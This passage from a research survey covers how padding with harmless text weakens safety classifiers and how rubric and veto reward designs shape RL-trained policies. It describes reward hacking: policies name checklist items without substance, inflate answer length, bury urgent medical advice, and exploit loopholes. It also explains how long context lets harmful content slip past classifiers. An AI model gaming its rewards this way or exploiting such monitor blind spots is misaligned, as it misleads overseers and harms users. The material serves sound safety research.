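The best measurements of dilution come from safety classifiers, which label a text safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took prompts and responses with known labels from 17 benchmarks and surrounded each with neutral Wikipedia text, bringing the total length to between about 250 and 32,000 words. They tested 15 classifiers, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.

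Unsafe recall, the share of unsafe texts that a classifier labels unsafe, fell by 50 points on average, from 73% to 23%. Safe recall, the equivalent for safe texts, rose by only 1.3 points. The table shows five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Unsafe recall, 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words | Safe recall, 250 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% | 81% | 80% |
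| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% | 67% | 78% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% | 92% | 98% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41% | 22% | 7% | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% | 84% | 57% |

Few chatbot answers run to 32,000 words, but a detailed one can reach 1,000, and the average had already dropped by 12 points at that length.

Safe recall changed little on average, but it rose for 11 of the 15 classifiers, which shows a shift towards "safe" verdicts. At 32,000 words, ShieldGemma labelled every text safe. The four classifiers whose safe recall did not rise sometimes gave output that did not fit the required format, which Chen and colleagues counted as wrong. WildGuard did this in 40% of cases at 32,000 words, so dilution explains only part of its collapse.

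In a longer text, the harmful passage makes up a smaller share and the classifier has more to process. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues filled whole texts with copies of the harmful passage. Unsafe recall fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest texts, compared with a matching figure of 51 points for neutral filler. By that measure, dilution accounts for about two-thirds of the 51-point loss.

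Length itself may explain the rest. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two language models could retrieve all the evidence they needed from a long text and still fail at the task. The repeated copies may also hide some of the effect of length, since they give a classifier many chances to detect the harm.

In a mixed response, the harmless text is usually on the same topic as the harmful part. When Chen and colleagues chose Wikipedia text related to the harmful passage, unsafe recall was 2 to 4 points higher than with random text. Dilution might therefore be slightly weaker in real answers, but the difference is small compared with the overall drop in recall. The position of the harmful passage mattered more than the topic of the text around it. In long responses, classifiers caught harm most often at the beginning and tended to miss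 it in the middle.

### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the classifiers. As the text grew 128-fold, the last token's attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. The verdict depends on a margin:

margin = logit(unsafe) − logit(safe)

A logit is the raw score the model gives a label before choosing one. On unsafe texts, the average margin shrank in all six classifiers. In several, the scores for many texts crossed zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". When copies of the harmful passage filled the text, attention to that passage did not fall and the margin showed no general decline.

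Attention, margin and recall also rose and fell together across the 48 combinations of classifier and length, even after the researchers adjusted for length. To test whether the link was causal, they hid parts of the texts from the classifiers. On texts of 8,000 words or more, hiding the neutral filler raised unsafe recall from 48% to 70%. When they instead hid the harmful passage and showed an equal amount of random filler, the classifiers still labelled 24% of the texts unsafe, so some of the apparent detections in long texts may be false alarms that happened to be correct.

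In another intervention, they selected the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by eight. This raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore influences the verdict, but boosting it recovered less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler did.

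### Checking the text in chunks

A simple remedy is to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classify each one, and label the whole text unsafe if any chunk is unsafe. Chen and colleagues chose the chunk size according to the length and type of text. Chunking raised the six classifiers' average F1 score for unsafe texts, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of "unsafe" verdicts that were correct, from 65 to 82 overall and from 40 to 79 for 32,000-word texts.

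However, chunking also caused more false alarms, and safe recall fell from 83% to 71%. Each additional chunk is another chance for a mistake. If one harmless chunk in 1,000 triggers an alarm, a text of 512 harmless chunks has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. With 64-word chunks, the measured false-alarm rate rose from 22% for 250-word texts to 75% for 32,000-word texts. Chunking can also separate facts that are dangerous only together, such as a child's age in one paragraph and an adult dose in another.

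Other remedies keep the text whole and change how the model combines information across tokens. Chen and colleagues sharpened the attention of selected heads by dividing their relevance scores by a number below 1. In the earlier example, dividing by 0.5 doubles the harmful tokens' score from 4 to 8 and raises their share of attention among 32,000 other tokens from 8% to 82%. Sharpening raised the average F1 score to 76, with fewer false alarms than chunking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and use the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so a long harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful part.

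### From classifiers to reward models

General language models show a similar weakness. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to pick out the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in numbered lists. When the researchers added neutral sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. In a separate test with the length fixed, the models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when those sentences made up more of the text, so length alone cannot explain the weakness.

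The models continued to estimate the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately, but they often picked the wrong ones. A model can apparently detect that a text contains harm without identifying the harmful sentences. The lists were random sentences with no connecting argument, so the task was quite different from judging an answer.

Neither study tested reward models. A preference reward model also computes its score from the last token, so the same competition for attention exists, but different training could make it more or less sensitive to a short harmful passage. Both studies also used filler of no value to the user, so they show how harmless text can hide a fault but provide little evidence on whether good advice can outweigh a fault the model has detected.

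Most of the evidence on how reward models handle long texts concerns long source documents. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to judge which of two answers fitted a source document better. Accuracy fell below 50% once the document reached 4,000 tokens, partly because the models stopped following the required format.

Newer models can do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% on a benchmark of this kind as documents grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% to 44%, although the group with the longest documents had only nine items. Dilution may therefore mainly affect smaller models, which developers often use as classifiers and reward models because they are cheap to run.

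### Helpful and harmless training in one model

Even if evidence of harm reaches the last token, training for helpfulness could interfere with how the model uses it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) studies this using 54 small reward models. They were trained from six base models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Each base model was trained in three ways, on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, on the harmlessness part, and on both, with three random seeds for each.

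Tanwar and Atanasova took the test items that at least one of the two specialised models got right and measured how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. They take this as a sign that the two goals interfere, but the measure sets a harsh standard. A model that always prefers refusals and one that always prefers answers would between them get nearly every safety item right, even though neither can recognise harm.

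The specialised models came close to that. The table shows their average accuracy on XSTest, which contains both requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Training data | Requests to refuse | Harmless requests | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 99% | 6% | 52% |
| Helpfulness | 12% | 91% | 51% |
| Both | 86% | 64% | 75% |

Only the mixed models could tell the two kinds of request apart with much success. They did worse on other tests, preferring the refusal only 42% of the time on one set of dangerous requests, compared with 96% for models trained on harmlessness alone.

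Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero and less spread out. If each strength is still worth as much, a dangerous answer needs fewer strengths to close the smaller gap with a safe one. But if every gap shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking does not change, and GRPO removes the change in scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

### Shared neurons

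To find where the two goals overlap inside the models, Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data, then ablated them by setting their activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

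Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that neurons that support one goal often suppress the other. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that ablation makes the models' choices more random. After ablation, the harmlessness models' accuracy on XSTest fell from 99% to 71% on requests that should be refused and rose from 6% to 33% on harmless ones. Both changes moved accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, as did most of the other changes on tests with two options.

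About half of the selected neurons were shared by the helpfulness and harmlessness models, compared with 30% expected by chance. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points. Because about half the neurons overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either specific group, but its size alone would hardly explain such a difference.

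The strongest evidence of conflict comes from activation patching. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed model and checked whether its accuracy rose or fell. A task scored +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was close to zero, so the conflict is clear only for harmlessness. The measure also ignores the size of each change.

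These experiments show that two goals can compete for the same neurons in a small reward model, but the finding may apply less to large ones. In one of the two model families, mixed training lowered accuracy by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion, although the other family showed no such trend. All the models also learned from one dataset, in which the harmlessness comparisons often favour refusals and the helpfulness comparisons favour answers. Much of the conflict may therefore be about whether to answer at all, which matters less for a useful answer that contains one dangerous dose.

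### Whether harm has its own place in the score

A reward model might represent harm separately from other qualities before it computes the score. To test this, Huo and colleagues froze existing reward models and trained linear classifiers on their activations at the last token. They trained one classifier to predict whether a response was harmful, and others to predict helpfulness, correctness and three more qualities.

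Accuracy on harm ranged from 54.5% to 90.9% across the reward models. Two models scored exactly 54.5%, which suggests that the classifier predicted the more common label every time. Yet these two models had some of the highest accuracies for helpfulness. The reward is a linear function of the classifiers' inputs, so if no linear classifier can detect harm from them, the reward cannot track harm well either. However, the classifiers made only one pass through their training data and might have done better with longer training.

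A successful classifier shows only that information about harm is present, but the reward may give that information little weight. Huo and colleagues found that reward models with more recoverable information about a quality trained policies that did better on that quality, with correlations above 0.8. But they varied the amount of training data across those ten reward models, and more data could have improved both the recoverable information and the policies.

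Separate representation would not amount to a veto. *HARVE* (2026), a method for making reward models harder to fool, relies on the fact that the last step is linear:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers at the last token and w₁ to w_d are fixed weights. Suppose h₁ measures helpfulness and h₂ measures harm. If the two are independent, harm subtracts the same penalty however helpful the answer is. For harm to veto a helpful answer, earlier layers would have to reduce h₁ whenever harm is present, so the two numbers would no longer be independent.

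Reward models with labelled parts make this trade-off explicit. *SAFER* (2025) gives the example of ArmoRM, which rates a response on qualities such as safety and honesty and takes a weighted sum of the ratings. The weights depend on the prompt but not on the response, so a dangerous dose in the response cannot increase the weight on safety. A rating also may not measure the quality it is named after. Nemotron's correctness ratings, for example, overlapped for right and wrong answers.

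*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that breaks its internal state into many features, each with its own weight in the score. A feature for guidance and support has a positive weight and activates on friendly closing lines such as "Take care!". Researchers could add an overdose recommendation to a helpful answer and see whether features like this one weaken. If only a harm feature changes, the model is subtracting a penalty. If the positive features weaken sharply, the overdose recommendation is cancelling credit for the rest of the answer, as a veto would.

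## Training experiments: summed checklists against criteria that cancel the score

A rubric reward combines its criteria by an explicit rule, so researchers can change the rule, keep the criteria fixed and compare the resulting policies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study of medical answers, did this in the most detail. A policy trained on a weighted sum met more items on its checklist but got worse at the things physicians had agreed mattered most.

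### Why a sum pays for easy criteria first

The standard rubric reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, each 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. Let wᵢ be the weight of criterion i and pᵢ the probability that the policy's response meets it. Apart from a cut-off that keeps the reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the sum of wᵢpᵢ, so raising pᵢ by a given amount adds wᵢ times that amount, however hard the criterion is to meet. If the weights are equal, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care adds as much to the reward as a reminder to drink water, which the model can already write.

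A simplified calculation shows which one training improves first. Suppose each update adjusts the log-odds of every criterion separately. The push on criterion i is then proportional to

wᵢ × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

If the reminder appears in 30% of responses and the right decision in 1%, training reinforces the reminder 21 times as strongly as the right decision. GRPO behaves similarly because it can reinforce only what appears in the sampled responses. In a real model the criteria are not separate, and the study presents its version of the argument as a claim about the objective, not a proof about the optimiser.

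### Higher coverage, worse answers

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, most of which had around 30 criteria. They used GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses per question, and a small Doubao model judged the responses. They then tested the trained models on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, in two ways. *Rubric coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians wrote and that training never used. One of these criteria is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

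In the smaller model, training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the summed checklist replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. In another case, the answer didn't advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in.

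A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did all of this scoring, and no clinician assessed the trained policies. On an existing set of physicians' judgements, its agreement score was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. The researchers also ran blind comparisons of two answers, without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

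### Testing the reward before training

The incentive is visible in the reward. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, made one kind of edit at a time, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. The table includes two alternative rewards that group the criteria.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
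| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With a summed checklist, deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it, while inserting the name of a checklist item raised it several times as much. A policy could therefore omit the key advice, add a medical term and get a higher score.

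Grouping the criteria stopped responses from gaining points for naming an item, but the missing advice didn't lower any of the three rewards much. That may be because the untrained model's answers already met few of the requirements. Once a group has failed, failing another of its criteria doesn't lower the score further.

### Grouping the same criteria

ProRubric, the study's own method, uses the conjunctive rule, in which a group of criteria earns its combined weight W only if all of them hold. A language model sorts each question's checklist into two to five groups before training begins. If the criteria are independent, a criterion pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds, so the same log-odds calculation now gives a push proportional to

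W × (probability that the whole group holds) × (1 − pᵢ)

Within a group, the criterion that the policy is least likely to meet therefore gets the strongest push, the reverse of the order under the sum. Suppose a group has one hard criterion that the policy meets 1% of the time and three easy ones that it meets 90% of the time each. The push on the hard criterion is about three times as strong as under the sum, and the push on each easy one is about 31 times weaker. But if the policy meets each easy criterion only 30% of the time, the push on the hard one is nine times weaker than under the sum, because the policy almost never meets all four criteria at once.

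Each group also has a failure clause. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups. The group about recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. But that group's weight is 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward from the other three. The judge reads a paragraph describing the whole group and returns one verdict, so whether one unmet criterion fails the group depends on the judge following instructions, not on code that multiplies separate verdicts.

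The table gives the main results for the smaller model, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
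| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more and had higher coverage than the summed checklist, but its policy still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. When two blind judges compared medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric's to the untrained model's, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80% of decided pairs.

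These results are better evidence against adding up separate criteria than for a veto. Asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10, with the checklist in view and no veto, worked as well as ProRubric. Giving each group partial credit did too, so the researchers don't claim that a hard conjunction is the better rule.

### Length, judges and other explanations

Halving the response limit shortened answers by 42% but barely changed their appropriateness. When the researchers capped both policies' answers at 2,048 tokens, ProRubric's answers won 83% of decided medical pairs against answers from the policy trained on the sum. Length may still matter more below the range that the main test covered. The shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and the trained policies that came closest to the untrained model in appropriateness all wrote answers of fewer than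 5,000 characters.

Those policies had a KL penalty during training. With the weighted sum, weak penalties lowered coverage and left appropriateness at 26 to 28. A stronger penalty restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4, so the policy had learned little. ProRubric with a moderate penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, which looks like a better compromise than its headline result.

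The choice of judge changes the size of the effect. GPT-5.6-luna ranked 11 policies in much the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But when Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, did the scoring, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28. On the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed in 27.5% of cases before training and about 45% afterwards. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the policy learning what Doubao models accept, and no combining rule would fix that.

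A missing criterion also explains part of the fall. The researchers added one item to every checklist that checks whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the user. It made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight. With this item, appropriateness under the ordinary sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, and under ProRubric it rose to 43.1. The improvement is unsurprising because the new item covers nearly what the physicians' criteria measure, but it suggests that the criteria a rubric omits matter about as much as how it combines the ones it includes.

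Ordinary fine-tuning led to higher appropriateness than training on any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same model to imitate published answers, each chosen from six for having the highest rubric score. Its appropriateness was 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Choosing among a few answers by rubric score evidently didn't harm appropriateness, so the damage seems to come from optimising hard for the sum. Fine-tuning did lower scores on other tests. The smaller model's score on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, fell from 65.2 to 59.5, below the scores of the policies trained on the sum and on ProRubric, and the larger model lost 12 points on a science test.

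On a general measure of appropriateness, training with the summed checklist lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in creative and other writing. ProRubric scored higher than the summed checklist in all four areas. On a benchmark of research questions, where users want broad coverage, the summed checklist scored slightly higher, with 62.9 against ProRubric's 61.1.

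### Equal weights, unequal influence

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help the sum. A weight also controls only part of a criterion's influence, because the judge's scores may hardly change when the criterion fails. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's *reward gain* as

Δ = (average score when a response meets it) − (average score when a response doesn't)

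A criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times Δ. Suppose a judge gives clear style 0.95 on average and unclear style 0.05, but gives safe doses 0.6 and dangerous doses 0.4. Δ is then 0.9 for style and 0.2 for doses. With equal weights, unclear style lowers the reward 4.5 times as much as a dangerous dose, and it still lowers the reward more if the weight on doses is tripled. With yes-or-no verdicts, Δ is the share of compliant responses that the judge passes minus the share of non-compliant ones that it passes, so a criterion loses effective weight when the judge often misses violations of it.

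The paper splits the reward difference between two responses exactly into three terms:

difference = base signal + imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. The imbalance term is positive if the response that meets more criteria also meets those with larger gains. The residual is the judge's remaining variation between responses.

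Suppose three criteria have gains of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Answer A meets the last two and answer B meets only the first. The base signal puts A ahead by 0.144, but the imbalance adds 0.311 in B's favour, so B wins by 0.167 even though it meets fewer criteria and the weights are equal.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the right answer and 86.4% when it favoured the wrong one. The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by rescaling the scores so that every gain was equal, using the true labels to calculate the gains. This lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors. If the gain is 0.2, a random error of 0.1 becomes 0.5.

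The paper's own method limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses. This prevents an overconfident judge from deciding the ranking on a minor point, but it also prevents a dangerous dose from outweighing everything else, even when the judge clearly detects it. The paper's standard for a correct ranking is itself compensatory, because it ranks the response that meets more criteria first.

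### Four ways to build a veto

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the content score to zero when a response fails an essential criterion. Over three sets of training data, its policies averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The method also changes the criteria, the judge and the scaling of scores, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from zeroing the score.

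Before applying the veto, the method rescales each criterion's scores within the group of sampled responses, so whether a response is vetoed depends partly on how the others scored. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and three responses score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on an essential criterion. The formula converts these to 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the third response passes even though its original score was below the pass mark.

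Conversely, stretching can reduce a good response's score to zero. If a group's scores on two essential criteria run from 0.90 to 0.98, a response with 0.95 on both gets 0.81 on each after stretching. The rule allows only one essential criterion to fall short of full marks, so this response gets zero.

**Constraints against gaming.** *CARE* multiplies the reward by a set of pass-or-fail constraints that it adds during training. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a reference answer by GPT-4.1 and looks for criteria that the response met only by exploiting a loophole. In one case, the task was to write a sports broadcast script, and the policy returned Python code, which satisfied a criterion that required only "a script". The judge then added a constraint requiring a broadcast script.

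This study tests a veto most directly. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same procedure for adding constraints, but in one version they averaged the constraints like any other criterion.

| Version | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric reward | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Added constraints, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
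| Added constraints, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Added constraints, veto, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |

The veto beat averaging on all three benchmarks of instruction-following and general quality. But it did worse than the ordinary rubric on two of them when the judge had no reference answer to help it identify loopholes. An audit suggests that the judge identified loopholes less reliably without the reference. Other frontier models agreed with 65% of its decisions about loopholes, compared with 95% when it had the reference. The benchmarks do not measure safety, so the result applies to responses that exploit loopholes and may not extend to dangerous advice.

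In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to question simulated patients over several turns. A judge rates each turn from −5 to 5 on eight qualities. A negative safety rating sets the reward to −1, whatever the other ratings are. A negative rating for reasoning or medical accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of the ratings, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

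The numbers produce a strict veto. A turn that avoids all three failures but has the worst possible ratings for everything else scores about −0.52, which is still higher than any inaccurate turn, and every inaccurate turn scores higher than any unsafe one. Under the sum alone, a turn rated −1 for safety and 5 for everything else would score 0.81. Lai and colleagues adopted the veto to prevent this "averaging-out".

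Removing the whole turn-by-turn reward lowered the model's HealthBench score from 36.3 to 32.6 and its diagnostic accuracy on a second benchmark from 60% to 52%. That reward also covers empathy, information gathering and other qualities, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from removing the veto.

The constraints in *CARE* also count towards the average, so a response gets some credit just for obeying them. With eight quality criteria and two constraints, a useless reply that obeys both constraints scores 0.2, while an excellent reply that breaks one scores 0. In a group of just these two, GRPO would move the policy towards the useless reply. A one-sided veto leaves the constraints out of the average, so obeying them adds nothing to the score, but breaking one still cancels it. Both replies then score 0, and neither is reinforced.

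This makes empty but compliant answers less attractive and removes any reward for replacing a harmful answer with a harmless but useless one. Once every response in a group complies, the two designs give the same GRPO update, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

A one-sided veto also needs care when the base score can be negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by zero would improve it. The rule then has to be

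S = base if the response complies, and min(base, 0) if it does not

Preference reward models have no natural zero, so a developer who uses one as the base must first choose a reference response.

### Penalties for flaws that a preference reward model rewards

A rubric can also correct a preference reward model during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduce Dynalize, which uses the reward

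r = preference score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and may add one new penalty to a list. A second model checks every response against the list. Penalties that no longer apply to any response are removed.

The researchers tested Dynalize on mental-health counselling and short stories. Trained on the preference score alone, the counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on an outside benchmark, then fell to 3.39 while its reward kept rising. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay". The story-writing policy put the word "galactic" in nearly every story, whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, the counselling policy peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84, and the stories also scored higher.

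These penalties are compensatory, so a habit that raises the preference score by more than 0.5 still raises the total score. This may be one reason why some of the most common habits became rarer but never disappeared. A penalty of this size is sensible for a habit such as opening with "Okay", since one such reply does no harm. A response that recommends a dangerous dose would need a much larger penalty or a veto.

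Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred response avoided the habits and the other had at least one. The new model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons was almost unchanged, at 78.6%, and a policy trained on it learned to exploit a mostly different set of habits. Penalties written during training can be adapted to such changes, but only after a fault is common enough to appear in a sample of 32, so a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000 would usually be missed.

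### When every response scores zero

A strict veto can leave the policy with nothing to learn from, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight replies about a child's fever that all give the wrong dose but otherwise differ widely in quality. The veto sets every reward to 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight adjusted rewards are 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update.

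How often this happens depends on how often the policy passes the veto and how many responses it writes.

| Chance that a response passes | All fail in a group of 8 | All fail in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |

If exactly one response in a group of eight passes, its adjusted reward is about 2.65 and the others get about −0.38, whether the passing response scored 0.2 or 0.9. The policy learns to avoid the fault but nothing yet about quality. Factuality rewards that are zero unless every claim is right have the same problem.

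Defenders of vetoes can reply that the signal from a summed score isn't worth training on in such a group. If all eight replies contain the wrong dose, a summed score trains the policy to write replies like the most polished one, including the wrong dose. The policy can learn to avoid the fault from other prompts, where some responses pass.

The ProRubric study offers some evidence of the drawback. With all the criteria in a single group, 63% to 66% of the sampled groups of responses had identical rewards. Appropriateness was no lower than with several groups of criteria, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, which is consistent with a weaker learning signal.

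Several designs reduce the problem:

- Splitting the checklist into groups, as in ProRubric, means that a response can fail one group and still earn reward for another.
- Partial credit separates responses that fail by different amounts. In the ProRubric study, it worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit.
- Larger samples help if the fault is common but not universal, at the cost of more computing.
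- Stretching scores within the group, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, lets the least bad response through. The price is that training then rewards a response that failed the criterion.
- Doctor-R1's two penalties rank an inaccurate turn above an unsafe one, although a group of uniformly unsafe turns still teaches nothing.

### False alarms and lost distinctions

A judge's mistake lowers a response's score far more under a veto. Wrongly failing one of ten equally weighted criteria lowers a weighted sum by a tenth of the maximum, but wrongly applying a veto reduces the score to zero. With five independent vetoes that each wrongly fire on 5% of sound responses, 23% of sound responses get zero. GRPO then pushes the policy away from some of its best answers.

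Random errors by the judge mostly slow training, but consistent ones train the policy to behave wrongly. If the judge always mistakes a warning about the maximum dose for a recommendation, the policy learns to leave the warning out. *CARE* acknowledges that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint, and its results without reference answers show how much harm that can do.

Missed faults are also a problem, because a response can keep its whole reward if the judge wrongly passes it on one criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* tested its judge on responses designed to win undeserved credit. The judge wrongly gave credit 18% of the time, though it was about 95% accurate on ordinary responses. Where possible, the judge only extracts a value, such as a number or a date, and code compares it with the right answer. Without that step, the error rate on the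 deceptive responses was 21%. Code could check a dose against a safe range in the same way, but it could not check whether an answer had missed the signs of an emergency.

Finally, a veto gives the same score to failures of different severity. In Doctor-R1, a turn with a safety rating of −1 and perfect ratings elsewhere gets the same reward as a turn with −5 for everything. If the first turn's safety rating rose from −1 to 0, its reward would jump from −1 to 0.84, so a small disagreement about safety can decide nearly the whole score. A lexicographic rule would still distinguish between unsafe turns, for example by scoring them from −1 to −0.8 according to how dangerous they are. The policy could then learn to make a dangerous answer less dangerous before it learns to write a safe one, but the jump in reward between unsafe and safe turns would remain.

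## Training experiments: one false claim or one wrong step

Researchers can compare averaging with a veto more cleanly using factual claims than rubric criteria, because they can count the false claims. A fact-checking program splits an answer into claims, looks up evidence for each one and counts how many are true. The averaging reward is *claim precision*, the share of claims that are true. The veto is an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if every claim is true and 0 otherwise.

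| Answer | Claim precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 19 true claims, 1 false | 0.95 | 0 |
| 39 true claims, 1 false | 0.975 | 0 |
| 10 true claims, 10 false | 0.50 | 0 |
| 19 true claims | 1 | 1 |
| 1 true claim | 1 | 1 |

Under claim precision, deleting the false claim from the first answer raises its score by 0.05, while keeping it and adding 20 true claims raises the score by 0.025. Under the all-or-nothing rule, only removing or correcting the false claim helps, but an answer with one false claim scores the same as an answer with ten. Neither rule scores 19 true claims higher than one, so both need something else to stop the policy from saying less.

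### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*) trained language models with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A response earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of web passages, and 0 otherwise.

The training prompts were real user questions whose existing answers contained checkable facts. Before training, the researchers searched Google for pages relevant to each existing answer, saved up to ten, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from the saved pages. Qwen3-32B, the verifier, read the prompt, the passages and the whole response in one pass. This single pass was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately.

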